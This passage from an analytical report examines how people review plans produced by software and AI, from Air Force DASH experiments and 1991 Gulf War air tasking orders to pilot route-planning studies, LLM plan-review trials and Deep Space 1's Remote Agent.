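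Evaluators can test a plan by simulating the battle instead of relying only on opinions. In tests of RAID, a program from the US defence research agency DARPA, a commander fought simulated urban battles with advice from either the software or a staff of four experts. *Predicting Enemy's Actions Improves Commander Decision-Making* (2016) reports that people controlled the forces on both sides and that the early battles paused every 15 minutes for new advice. According to *Validation of Information Fusion* (2016), the team ran experiments about every six months from 2004 to 2006, with 20 to 30 war games in each.

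This kind of test measures whether advice helps against an opponent who reacts. But the result depends on how well the simulator represents combat, and the RAID commanders worked in a conference room without the stress of a real battle.

### From COA-GPT to the DASH experiments

Recent systems can draft a course of action in seconds. *COA-GPT* (Goecks, 2024) describes a program that gives a large language model excerpts of military doctrine along with text and images about the mission. The model drafts courses of action, and the commander can ask for changes before approving one. Goecks tested the program in a military version of the computer game StarCraft II, comparing it with a human expert and with programs that had learned by trial and error. The game simulates each plan, but a plan that wins in the game could still fail on a real battlefield.

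The US Air Force has compared software with its own personnel in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The series began in Las Vegas in April 2025, when service members and software developers worked together for two weeks, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*.

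The US Air Force's DASH-2 experiment, in August 2025, covered recommendations for attacking targets. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports that software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as human-only teams. The Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* adds that two companies' programs each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. It describes the software as about as accurate as people. In one case, one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

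DASH-3 tested full courses of action, which had to account for risk, fuel, timing and routes. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the team behind the experiments, reports in the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that software produced them in under a minute and that 97% of those from the best system were viable. People typically took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their options were viable.

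Those percentages compare the best software with typical human performance. A fairer comparison would use the average program or add the best human team. Nineteen minutes is also far less than the hours an Army staff normally spends, so the 48% is for people working very quickly. The result also depends on who decided which options were viable, and on whether they knew which came from software (Kott's judges did not).

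Officers' accounts of the software's reliability seem to conflict. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, an officer was more cautious about DASH-2 than the Air Force's press release and stressed that a human has to decide whether a recommendation is right. Ohlund told the Air Force that his team had seen no hallucinations in DASH-3. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts his statement with other Air Force tests in which planning algorithms made subtle errors.

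These accounts can all be true. DASH-2 and DASH-3 involved different tasks, and the 97% applies only to the best program in DASH-3. "No hallucinations" is also a narrower claim than "no errors". A hallucination is something the software made up, such as an aircraft that doesn't exist, but a plan that uses only real aircraft can still send one too far to return on its fuel. Even the best DASH-3 program produced some options that were not viable, and a commander needs to know which ones.

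### Do more options help the commander?

At the DASH-2 rate, each program produced about 300 solutions per problem. If 70% are valid, about 90 are invalid, and even at 97%, about nine are. A reviewer who spends one minute on each solution needs about five hours, so the time saved in writing plans is spent reading them.

Each extra option also adds less benefit than the one before. Suppose the quality of plans is spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the commander can always recognise the best. The best of three plans scores 75 on average, and the best of ten about 91. Going from ten plans to 300 adds only about nine points and gives the commander 30 times as much to read.

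A program can shorten the list, as FOX-GA does, but then the commander depends on its scoring. Suppose one plan in 100 contains a mistake that the program doesn't detect and that makes the plan score higher than every sound one. The chance that a flawed plan ranks first is then about 10% in a set of ten and 95% in a set of 300. The more plans the program scores, the more important it is to check the highest-ranked ones with a different model, or with people who know what the scoring leaves out.

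More options probably help most when they show the commander something the staff had not considered. Weasel's results with intermediates support this, though they concern enemy options. Rasch and colleagues argue that faster tools would let staffs explore more unusual plans, but they asked both groups in their trial for exactly three courses of action, so it could not show whether officers with more time would have considered a fourth.

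## Reviewing air tasking orders with thousands of sorties

After a commander chooses how to fight an air campaign, staff must turn that choice into a daily air tasking order, which assigns each unit its targets, times, weapons and tankers. In the 1991 war against Iraq, coalition aircraft flew an average of 2,847 sorties (flights by one aircraft) a day, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993). The survey says the order sometimes ran to about 1,000 pages, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How to Command and Control a War* describes a 600-page computer printout.

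People wrote the 1991 order, and computers mainly stored and transmitted it. The order therefore shows how well people can review a very large plan, whether people or machines wrote it.

### From guidance to take-off

The U.S. Air Force's *The Tasking Cycle* divides air tasking into six stages. In 1991, staff began planning at 08:00 for flights that started at 05:00 two days later, so they had 45 hours to do everything before the first take-off.

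| Stage | What staff did in 1991 | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | Set priorities for the next attacks | General Schwarzkopf, the theatre commander, and Lieutenant General Horner, the air commander |
| Target development | Reviewed suggested targets and kept a master list | The targeting cell |
| Weapons and aircraft | Drafted a master attack plan, then chose weapons and grouped aircraft | Brigadier General Glosson, who signed the plan |
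| Order production | Added tankers and airspace, then typed the order into a computer | A separate order division |
| Execution | Planned each flight and handled late changes | The units, and operations officers who approved changes |
| Assessment | Collected pilots' reports and other evidence of damage | The targeting cell, which decided what to attack again |

Glosson signed the master attack plan, which had much less detail than the finished order. Each line gave a time, a target, and the number and type of aircraft. Overnight, officers who specialised in each type of aircraft filled in worksheets with weapons, aiming points and supporting aircraft. They had no checklist, although the B-52 representative, for example, looked over the bombers' targets for obvious mistakes. The order division worked from these worksheets and in most cases never saw the master attack plan.

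Assessment of the strikes was also patchy. The targeting cell didn't receive pilots' reports systematically, and only a few types of aircraft could film where their bombs landed. On 9 February, a radar aircraft's log recorded a successful attack on four gun emplacements, but the attacking crews reported the damage as unknown.

### Thirty-six seconds for each sortie

Suppose six reviewers have four hours to review an order with 2,400 sorties, the most the 1991 planning system was designed to support. That allows 36 seconds of one reviewer's time for each sortie, which may be enough to notice a missing weapon, but not to check whether the tanker will be in the right place.

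The sorties also depend on each other. Any two might need the same tanker or pass through the same airspace at the same time. With 2,400 sorties, there are about 2.9 million pairs, and the reviewers would have 0.03 seconds for each pair. With 3,000 sorties, they would have 29 seconds for each sortie, and the number of pairs would rise to 4.5 million.

Reviewers can save time by reading the order in packages, which are groups of aircraft that support one another in an attack. If the 2,400 sorties formed 120 packages of 20, reviewers would have 12 minutes for each package, but only 22,800 of the pairs of sorties would fall inside a package. Most of the remaining pairs are harmless because the aircraft are hours or hundreds of miles apart, but a reviewer who reads one package at a time will miss the dangerous ones.

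### How the order held up in 1991

Staff spent five months preparing the first two days of the air campaign. Horner thought the result was "too precise", because a change to one mission affected many others. In December 1990, staff took a week to work through the effects of a few changes. The first day's planners were surprised that it passed without four or five mid-air collisions involving tankers. Even after months of checking, they were evidently not convinced that the plan was free of dangerous conflicts.

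Horner also stopped them from completing the third day's order in advance, because he wanted them to learn to plan while the enemy was reacting. The number of changes rose quickly, according to the U.S. Air Force survey.

| Day of the campaign | Sorties planned | Sorties changed after publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,759 | 0 |
| 2 | 2,900 | 68 |
| 3 | 2,441 | 449 |
| 5 | 2,286 | 975 |
| 13 | 2,914 | 220 |
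| 42 | 2,911 | 981 |

The air tasking order for the third day was due out at 18:00. Staff had expected to assemble it in two or three hours, but they needed nine or ten. By 22:00 they had finished only 30 to 40% of it, and Major General John Corder, the deputy commander for operations, sent the units the finished part. According to Glosson, the order came out between 18:00 and 21:00 for about the first three weeks. He wanted it by 17:00 at the latest because every hour of delay left the units less time to plan.

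Tankers caused much of the trouble on the third and fourth days. The order had matched particular tankers to particular strike aircraft, and staff could no longer work out such a tight timetable in the time available. They began sending tankers to fixed areas instead, where aircraft could refuel as needed. Like Hubble's planning windows, this looser plan had fewer exact times to get wrong. Staff also scheduled 20 to 40 fewer tanker flights a day, which left spare tankers for emergencies.

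Over 43 days, the log recorded about 23,000 changes, or roughly one for every five planned sorties. Bad weather accounted for 395 of the changes on the fifth day, and others followed new intelligence or broken aircraft. The log doesn't separate corrections of mistakes from changes of mind, so this ratio isn't an error rate. The log is also incomplete, because staff made some changes by telephone.

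Late changes could also introduce errors. F-117 crews reported that changes to more than four lines "became dangerous" because they had to rush their checks for conflicts and enemy defences. F-15E crews wanted at least six hours' notice. RAND's Leland Joe and Dan Gonzales, quoted in the U.S. Air Force survey, found that some changes reached units without the aiming points or target images needed for precision weapons.

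Glosson did not see the changes as a problem. He argued that a plan had to adapt to the weather and intelligence, and one of his colleagues added that it made no sense to attack a target that was already destroyed. This justifies cancelling a sortie at short notice, but not necessarily giving it a new target. Staff could often have put the new target in the order for two days later, as one member of the targeting cell suggested at the time. The cell had a deadline for changes until a reorganisation in December 1990. After that, it could change targets and times at any point without justifying the changes to anyone else on the staff.

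### Two errors that reached the published order

For 2 February 1991, staff planned to send 20 F-111F aircraft against two airfields in western Iraq. In the handwritten plan, the line for a chemical weapons bunker at one of them, H-3, had the reference number for the whole airfield. Someone caught the error in review and corrected the number on the worksheets, but the wrong number stayed in the master attack plan.

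A more serious mismatch followed. After the worksheets had gone to the order division, the targeting cell revised the master attack plan so that all 16 aircraft bound for H-3 would attack chemical bunkers. General Glosson signed this version, but apparently nobody told the order division. The published order sent only four aircraft against a bunker and the other 12 mainly against aircraft shelters.

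Two aircraft hit chemical bunkers and five others reported hitting their targets, but the survey's historians could not establish which version of the plan those targets came from. They had picked this mission at random, along with one from 9 February, for which the worksheets and the final plan matched. Two cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but finding a mismatch in one of them suggests that such mismatches were not extremely rare.

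In the other documented error, the worksheets for 21 January assigned the same radar-jamming and anti-radar aircraft to protect F-16s near Baghdad and F-111s near Tallil. The two targets were about 200 miles apart and the attacks about 11 hours apart, so the same flights could not have supported both. The conflict went into the published order, which also listed a different airfield, H2, as the F-111s' target. The historians found no record of who changed the target or why.

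A reviewer who looked at the F-16 package or the F-111s alone would have seen the right kinds of supporting aircraft. The reviewer would have had to compare the two to see the mistake.

### Alternatives to reading every line

Staff can reduce the amount they have to read in several ways, each of which leaves different errors unseen.

| Method | What people read | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
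| Review by exception | Sorties that software or staff have flagged | Faults that no flag covers |
| Sampling | A random selection of sorties | Most individual faults, especially rare ones |
| Approving guidance and apportionment | Priorities and each task's share of the sorties | Sorties that don't follow the guidance |
| Delegation by function | One specialist area, such as tankers | Clashes between areas |
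| Automatic conflict checks | A list of clashes | Wrong entries that don't clash with anything |

Suppose 24 of the order's 2,400 sorties are faulty. In review by exception, a program might flag 120 sorties, including 18 of the faulty ones. The six reviewers would then have 12 minutes for each flagged sortie and could probably recognise most of the 18 faults. But nobody would review the other six faulty sorties, and a short list of flags could easily make the order look safer than it is.

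With sampling, the reviewers might check 240 sorties at random, spending six minutes on each. Even if they recognised every fault they saw, they would find 2.4 on average and miss more than 21. Sampling is particularly poor at finding conflicts, because the chance that both sorties in a conflicting pair are in the sample is only about 1%. A careful reviewer might still look up the partner of a suspicious sortie.

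Sampling is better for judging the order as a whole. If the reviewers found no faults in 240 sorties, they could be fairly confident that no more than about 30 of the 2,400 were faulty. If they found ten, they would have good reason to send the whole order back. A random sample can also reveal a kind of fault that nobody thought to write a flag for.

Apportionment is the commander's division of the available flying among tasks, such as attacking airfields or supporting troops. A commander can consider this division properly in an hour, but nobody can do the same for 2,400 individual sorties. In the Gulf War, staff delegated more of the planning for aircraft based in Turkey. At first, Lieutenant Colonel David Deptula, who led planning for strategic targets, gave officers there a list of targets and let them plan the attacks. Later they proposed the targets too, and he left their plans alone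 if the targets matched his guidance. This was quick, and the officers in Turkey knew their aircraft and area better than he did. But checking only the targets would not reveal that an attack plan lacked a tanker.

Delegating review by function gives each part of the order to a reviewer who understands it. The 1991 staff already worked largely this way, and both documented errors arose where one group's work had to fit with another's. More specialists would not have helped unless someone was responsible for comparing their results.

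Commanders can also delegate the choice of target. For 9 February, the order gave pairs of F-15Es 15-minute slots over the battlefield, with a backup target. An officer aboard a radar aircraft chose the actual target once the F-15Es were in the air. Anyone reviewing the order could check that the aircraft would be available, but not what they would bomb. Delegating the choice was faster. On another occasion, Schwarzkopf saw a radar image of an Iraqi convoy and personally ordered an attack, but the image was several hours old by the time it reached Horner's staff, and the radar aircraft had already directed an attack on the convoy.

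A program could easily have found the error of 21 January by listing every commitment of each supporting aircraft and looking for impossible combinations. It could compare all 2.9 million pairs in an order. To find the error of 2 February, it would have had to compare the order with the plan that Glosson signed, because aircraft shelters are valid targets and the published order was consistent.

These methods work best together. Software can check every pair of sorties for known conflicts, and people can examine the flagged sorties, plus a small random sample to see whether the software missed anything. Comparing the final order with the approved plan takes little effort and would have been the most useful addition in 1991.

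### From typed orders to KRADOS

Glosson called assembling the order a "mechanical cookbook process" that needed modern computers and a few sergeants. He was partly right, since software copies target numbers from one document to another better than people do. But when two packages need the same jamming aircraft, somebody has to decide which attack matters more.

In 1991, staff worked out the order themselves, then typed it into the Computer Assisted Force Management System, which sent it to the units. The number of sorties pushed the system close to its limits.

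The 609th Air Operations Center in Qatar, which runs US air operations in the Middle East, was still using a later system, the Theater Battle Management Core System (TBMCS), three decades after the war. Katz and Ising (2021) quote a complaint from the centre that TBMCS "continues to give us problems". They worked for Kessel Run, the Air Force software organisation that was building its replacement, so they had a stake in how the two systems compared.

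Kessel Run started with separate tools. Jigsaw, introduced in 2017, helps staff plan aerial refuelling. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, five or six people used to spend eight hours or more a day moving magnets around a whiteboard, while one or two people using Jigsaw needed two or three hours. Air Force Reserve Command reports a smaller improvement, from 8–12 hours to four. The magazine's account includes the reduction in people as well as hours, which may explain part of the difference, but the two accounts also give different times for the job with Jigsaw.

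Estimates of the fuel saved vary more widely. The magazine gives 400,000 to 500,000 pounds a week, while Federal News Network gives about 200,000 gallons, roughly three times as much. The higher figure could reflect wider use of the tool or a different way of counting.

Jigsaw at first digitised the whiteboard and made refuelling routes more efficient. The Air Force later began adding automatic planning, which an official predicted would increase the fuel savings to about a million gallons a week. Automatic planning could also make the tanker plan harder for staff to explain, as it did with MAPGEN's rover plans.

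Another tool, Slapshot, helps staff build the master air attack plan, the modern form of the document that Glosson signed. DVIDS, the US military's media service, reports that Slapshot replaced manual data entry and quality checks, often done in spreadsheets. It displays which aircraft will carry out each task. This description suggests that Slapshot organises and checks people's choices rather than making them itself.

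Kessel Run then combined its tools in a suite called KRADOS. According to Volpe (2021), it automates planning functions that staff had done by hand or in separate programs. The 609th first used KRADOS for operational planning in May 2021, before it had produced a tasking order. An officer quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFCENT Can Now Generate Air Tasking Orders in the Cloud* said that the centre was "taking a little risk" by adopting it early. KRADOS replaced TBMCS there on 20 November 2022, according to Kessel Run's *AFCENT’s 609th CAOC shifts to user-focused software suite*.

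A suite of tools that share data should prevent some of the errors of 1991. If the attack plan and the order draw on the same record, a change to one appears in the other, and the general and the crews see the same target. But a wrong entry also spreads to every document. In 1991, the worksheets had the right number for the bunker at H-3 while the plan had the wrong one, so anyone who compared them could have noticed the error. With one shared record, both would have had the same number, and comparing them would not have revealed a mistake.

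Savings in hours and fuel don't show whether reviewers find more errors, and they come from a much smaller operation than the Gulf War. Air Force Reserve Command says Jigsaw improved tanker use by 3.6% and saved 1.8 tanker sorties a day. If both figures have the same baseline, the centre was planning about 50 tanker sorties a day, compared with about 250 in 1991. The DASH experiments of 2025 tested software on separate problems, not on a whole day's order in which thousands of sorties compete for the same tankers and airspace.

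## How reviewers come to accept a bad plan

An air tasking order contains too many sorties for anyone to study each one, so some errors are bound to get through. But people also accept bad plans that they have time to study. Researchers have tested this by giving people a computer-generated plan with a known weakness and counting how many choose it.

### Thirty pilots and a storm over Texas

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) tested 30 airline pilots with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying experience. Each pilot used a map, weather displays and a flight log to reroute a simulated airliner around bad weather, so a poor choice had no real consequences for them.

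The pilots used one of three versions of the planning program, with ten pilots in each group:

- **Sketching only:** the pilot picked the route point by point, and the program calculated fuel, arrival time and altitudes.
- **Suggestions on request:** the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain, and ask for the shortest route within them.
- **Automatic suggestion:** the program also displayed a route that avoided all forecast turbulence and rain, without waiting for the pilot to ask.

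Everyone planned the same four flights in the same order.

| Flight | Choice counted | Sketching only | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland to Northbrook | The program's northern route | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Oakland to Joliet | A slower southern route | 4 of 10 | At most 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Cheyenne to San Antonio | The program's poor eastern route | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
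| Albuquerque to New Orleans | A northern route like the program's | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The researchers chose the third flight because they knew the program would handle it badly. The program suggested a route between two severe thunderstorms, which could have grown and merged. It treated the forecast as certain, so it did not account for the risk of flying through a narrow gap. A route farther west was better, although it crossed some forecast turbulence near the end.

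Smith, McCoy and colleagues write in their NASA report on an experiment with 20 pilots, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor eastern route (four pilots compared with one). If five of the 20 would have chosen that route with either design, random assignment would still have put at least four of them in the same group about 30% of the time.

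The first flight gives much stronger evidence that suggestions change what people choose. Nine pilots in each assisted group took the program's route, compared with only two of the sketchers, and the difference was statistically significant. We can be fairly confident that the suggestions influenced the pilots, but less confident about how often they led to a bad choice, because all the routes were reasonable.

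*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes how the researchers repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. Smith (1997) concludes from both groups, in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, that an early suggestion can change how people assess the situation as well as how they compare solutions. A poor suggestion can strongly influence them towards a poor decision.

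### How a suggestion changes the search

Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation for the Texas result, although automation bias is the obvious one. Nine of the ten pilots who received the automatic suggestion also worked out a substantially different route in detail, compared with five of the sketchers and three of those who could request suggestions. All 30 pilots looked at the weather radar.

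Several pilots in the automatic group made a mistake when comparing routes. They looked at the suggested eastern route, worked out a western one, and rejected the western one because it had moderate turbulence near the end. They then took the eastern route by default, without considering what would happen if the storm forecast was wrong. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

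The suggestions also affected how closely pilots looked at the map. On the Portland flight, pilots who sketched their own routes had to decide at one point whether to continue north of the storm or turn towards the destination. They zoomed in to choose the next point and could see how close the shorter route came to the storm. Many then wondered whether the storm might move, and six of the ten chose a more cautious route. Pilots given a suggested route usually viewed it on the national map, where it seemed clear of the weather.

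The researchers had made a similar mistake. They had expected suggestions to make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but did not realise that this would matter on the Portland flight until they saw the results.

The effect of a suggestion's timing is less clear. On the Texas flight, four pilots who received an automatic suggestion chose the poor route, compared with three who could ask for one. But the program suggested the eastern route only to pilots who asked to avoid all turbulence and rain, so some of the second group may never have seen it.

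People can also reach a bad plan without any suggestion. The pilot who sketched an eastern route chose each point by looking at the weather just ahead and never compared whole routes. He, too, said afterwards that the western route was clearly better. Another person's sketched route went all the way around the eastern side of the storms and used 24% more fuel than the western route.

### Were the pilots in a hurry?

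Time pressure is unlikely to explain the Texas result, because the three-hour session, about half of it training, left roughly 20 minutes for each flight. It could still matter in a headquarters or a control room, where people often turn to an automatic planner because they are short of time. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues call such planners critical for small teams supervising many vehicles, but warn that they can be brittle when something unexpected happens.

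In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues analysed results from 16 people, mostly from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who planned a simulated missile strike. Participants had five minutes to match missiles with missions, either by hand or by asking the program for a solution. In one of two runs, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to plan again.

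The odds of using the program more often were about twice as high in the run with the new orders. If half the participants used it in the calm run, for example, doubled odds would mean that two-thirds used it in the hurried one. But the new orders also gave participants a second plan to make, so some of the extra use may not have been due to feeling rushed.

Overall performance did not differ significantly between the two runs. The best result under pressure came from someone who let the program build a new plan and then swapped one pair of missiles. Several others said afterwards that they should have used the program but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. In this experiment, time pressure may have led some people to use the program too little.

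The program's plans usually weren't the best available, but they always satisfied the hard rules. The experiment therefore can't show whether people in a hurry would accept an invalid plan.

### When accepting the suggestion is reasonable

A pilot who trusts a program that is usually right may be making a sensible choice. The program had already given the pilots two good suggestions before the Texas flight. On the Oakland flight, four of the ten sketchers also took a southern route that used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three of the sketchers hadn't checked the wind map.

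Because all the pilots planned the flights in the same order, the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing a suggestion from the effect of the trust they had already developed in the program. Giving half of them the Texas flight first would have helped.

Suppose an airline plans 1,000 flights, of which 990 resemble the Oakland case and ten resemble the Texas case. If the results from these small groups held, the two extremes would compare like this:

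| | Sketching only | Automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Flights that take the slower route | 396 | 0 |
| Flights that take the poor route between storms | 1 | 4 |

The automatic suggestion saves about 53 hours of flying but sends three more flights between severe storms. An airline would have to decide whether that is worthwhile. For a rover that nobody can repair, even one extra serious error could outweigh years of small savings.

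Cummings and Bruni (2010), in *Human-Automation Collaboration in Complex Multivariate Resource Allocation Decision Support Systems*, compared three ways of dividing military mission planning between people and software. None was clearly best across their measures. They recommend weighing the benefits and drawbacks for each use, including the operator's workload.

### Reviewing plans from a language model

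*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a larger experiment with 248 people recruited online. An assistant based on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model much weaker than today's, wrote step-by-step plans for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight, and then carried them out in a simulation. Three of the plans had flaws.

The researchers split participants into four groups by whether they could edit the plans and whether they could check and correct each action as the assistant carried it out. About half the participants had each option. The researchers asked every participant whether they trusted each plan to give a correct result.

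Among the participants who couldn't edit the plans, an average of about 87% trusted each flawed plan and about 87% trusted each correct one, so their answers gave almost no information about which plans were good.

Some of this trust was more reasonable than it looks. The researchers marked the credit card plan as flawed because at least one step didn't match the action the task required, but the plan still produced the right result 78% of the time when the assistant ran it without help.

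The currency exchange plan is a clearer example of people trusting a bad plan. The task was to buy euros with dollars and then sell some more dollars, and the plan put both transactions in one step. The assistant could perform only one action per step, so it skipped a transaction. The plan always failed unless someone edited it, yet 89% of participants in the fully automatic group trusted it.

The instructions explained the rule about one action per step to participants who could edit plans, but only 10% to 13% of them got the currency exchange right. A plan that reads well in ordinary language can still fail when software converts it into actions, and reviewers need to know how the conversion works to spot this.

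Editing lowered the average quality of all three plans that had been correct at the start. For one of them, which set an alarm, the success rate was 89% to 95% for people who couldn't edit the plan and 75% to 82% for those who could. An approval process that lets people fix errors in a plan also has to account for the errors they might add.

Checking the actions helped when the plan was sound but the assistant carried it out badly. When planning a trip to Japan, the assistant often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who checked each action got a correct result 22% to 23% of the time, compared with 3% to 6% for those who didn't. Rover teams similarly check commands after approving a plan.

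### Would trained operators do better?

The 87% figure from the study by He and colleagues is weak evidence of how often a mission team would trust a flawed plan, because a rover operator knows far more about the work than someone booking an imaginary trip. The study's participants expected to spend about 30 minutes on six tasks and earned a five-pence bonus for each good plan or correct result. Half the plans were also flawed, which would be an alarming rate for a real planner.

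Still, general experience protects reviewers less than we might expect. Layton and colleagues found no apparent link between the pilots' performance and their flying experience. In the Weasel experiment described earlier, some experts left out the same enemy options that the program had left off its list. In He and colleagues' study, participants with more experience of automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging whether a task had succeeded.

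Operators' knowledge of what a particular plan leaves out probably matters more. Before Perseverance's AI-planned drives, the drivers corrected the route near some sand ripples because they had ground images that the model lacked. In the Texas case, the pilots and the program had the same forecast, so the pilots had to remember that the forecast might be wrong and doubt a route that looked fine on the map.

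The experiments also tested people working alone. A mission team has several reviewers with different knowledge, which should help if they examine the plan separately. It may help less if they all see the same suggestion first.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The pilots who had to sketch their own routes chose the poor Texas route least often. But they never saw a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when people make a plan and then compare it with the program's. Planning first may help people understand a problem, but it doesn't stop them from abandoning a good idea later. Some of Weasel's users wrote their own list first and still repeated the program's omission.

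A program can also help people plan without giving them a finished answer. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) reports a study of 32 professional pilots choosing where to divert a flight. It compares recommendations with continuous support, which helps pilots as they work through a decision. Continuous support helped them think beyond the system's limits, and they decided faster when they also had recommendations. These results are encouraging, but they don't measure how often pilots would accept a bad recommendation.

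Layton and colleagues suggest that the program should show the best route on each side of a storm and let the pilot choose. They did not test this, and they warn that people might fixate on the displayed routes and miss a better one. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group had already considered more than one kind of route, so showing two routes may not be enough.

A more useful comparison would ask the same questions about both. Here is an example with invented distances:

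| Question | Eastern route | Western route |
|---|---|---|
| How much turbulence is forecast? | None | Moderate near the end |
| How far is the nearest storm expected to be? | 20 miles | 60 miles |
| What if that storm is 30 miles closer than forecast? | The route enters the storm | It is still 30 miles away |

The third question reveals the program's weakness, but someone has to know that uncertain forecasts matter before they can add the question to the table.

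A general warning about a model's limits isn't much help to reviewers. Boussemart and colleagues told participants that a program's solutions would be correct but probably not the best. Some participants responded by refusing to use the program at all, and an experienced Air Force officer considered its plans good enough, but neither response depended on whether a particular plan was good.

*Decision Support Systems for Route Planning* (2022) identifies as a major issue that it is difficult to see how a program solves a problem. A warning about the plan under review, such as "this route is safe only if the storm stays within 20 miles of its forecast position", would be more useful to the reviewer than seeing how the program works. The warning would also need to be hard to overlook, since some of Layton and colleagues' pilots planned the start of their flight using the forecast instead of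 the current weather, apparently without realising which was on the screen.

In critiquing, the person makes the plan and the program flags problems with it. This avoids steering the person towards a route at the start, but can still catch mistakes. On the Oakland flight, a critiquing program could have warned a pilot who chose the southern route about its strong headwinds. RAXEM 2's warnings to Mars Express operators work in a similar way.

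However, a critic that also treated the forecast as certain would have approved the eastern route over Texas. Layton and colleagues therefore proposed, but had not tested, a warning for routes that come too close to a developing storm. To give this warning, the program would have to allow for changes in the weather.

Planting errors in practice plans can show how well reviewers find them. Suppose reviewers find 15 of 20 planted errors, or 75%, and also find six genuine ones. If both kinds are equally hard to spot, the plans probably contained about eight genuine errors, and the reviewers missed about two. The estimate will be too optimistic if the planted errors are easier to spot, which is likely when the people who plant them can only think of familiar mistakes.

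The experiments on pilots, Weasel and language models used flawed plans to measure performance, but none tested whether practising on such plans makes reviewers better. Boussemart and colleagues' participants improved between their first and second runs, but they were still learning the program. A mission that trained reviewers on flawed plans would have to keep those plans separate from real ones so that nobody sends a planted error to the spacecraft.

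## Handing planning to the spacecraft in stages: Deep Space 1 and Earth Observing-1

A planner on board a spacecraft can make a plan and start carrying it out before anyone on Earth has seen it. People must instead approve the goals they send, the planner's model, the results of tests on other plans, and a way to take back control. NASA tried this on the Deep Space 1 probe in 1999 and on the Earth Observing-1 satellite from 2003.

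### Two goals instead of a list of commands

Deep Space 1 launched in October 1998 to test 12 new technologies. One was the Remote Agent, software from NASA's Ames Research Center and JPL that controlled the spacecraft during parts of one week in May 1999. Operators set it only two goals (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, *Remote Agent Experiment*, 2000). The software had to spend an hour a day working out the spacecraft's position, and it could run the ion engine for at most 12 hours.

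The planner turned these goals into activities. Deep Space 1 found its position by photographing asteroids, so the planner queried the navigation software for which asteroids to use and the attitude-control software for how long each turn would take. It then scheduled the turns, photographs and engine firing around each other. The resulting plan was flexible, like MAPGEN's plans.

A plan contained only 15 to 25 executable activities and took 50 to 90 minutes to generate. A person could easily have read it, but the spacecraft executed it without waiting for anyone to do so.

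A second program, the executive, carried out the plan. It broke each activity into commands, sent them one at a time and checked that they had worked. If a device failed, a third program, Livingstone, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair. If the repair didn't work, the executive abandoned the plan, put the spacecraft in a safe idle state and had the planner generate a new plan starting from that state.

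### Testing plans that nobody would approve

The planner could fail by producing an incorrect plan, or by not finding any plan in the time allowed. Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000), in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, explain how the team tested for both. Spacecraft engineers reviewed the requirements in plain English. Testers expressed the same requirements in formal logic, and a program checked every test plan against them. The engineers approved the rules, and software applied them to more plans than the engineers could have read. But if everyone had forgotten a requirement, the program would not have checked for it.

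The tests varied 20 settings, such as the planning start time and the length of a turn. Even three values for each would give about 3.5 billion combinations, so the testers chose cases so that every pair of selected values appeared together at least once. The resulting 289 cases took six work-weeks to run and analyse.

This method finds errors that depend on one or two settings but can miss those that depend on three. It missed one such error, which the team found by chance. The error arose only with certain combinations of the engine's start-up time, the time until the next photography session and the length of the first turn.

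Late changes caused more trouble. The team had built its tests around a 12-hour scenario and a six-day one. In March 1999 the mission's managers ruled out switching off the camera and cut the engine time, so the team replaced the six-day scenario with a two-day version. This version had less slack between activities, so the planner sometimes ran out of time before finding a plan. The tests had also assumed that turns took no more than 20 minutes, but some took over an hour.

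The team did not have time to redo the full set of tests, so it focused on what would happen if the planner had to restart partway through. It ran 88 cases around the moments when the structure of the plan would change. The results suggested that the planner would fail at about 0.5% of possible start times, or roughly 14 minutes in total over two days. The team prepared a procedure for such a failure.

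Engineers for each spacecraft system also reviewed a sample of the Remote Agent's behaviour. They read the records of test runs in which nothing unexpected happened, and software checked those runs against flight rules (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999, *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*).

Finally, a single command could switch off the Remote Agent completely. Controllers could send it from Earth, or the spacecraft's existing fault-protection software could issue it. The Remote Agent reacted to faults slightly earlier than that software, so it could try to fix a problem first. If it took too long, the fault-protection software would shut it down and take over.

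### Twenty hours of control, then a deadlock

The team had planned to begin with the 12-hour scenario, using a plan made on Earth, and let the spacecraft plan for itself only after that had worked. But an unrelated fault on 6 May took about a week to fix, and managers also wanted time to prepare for an asteroid encounter in July. They skipped the 12-hour scenario and started with the two-day one.

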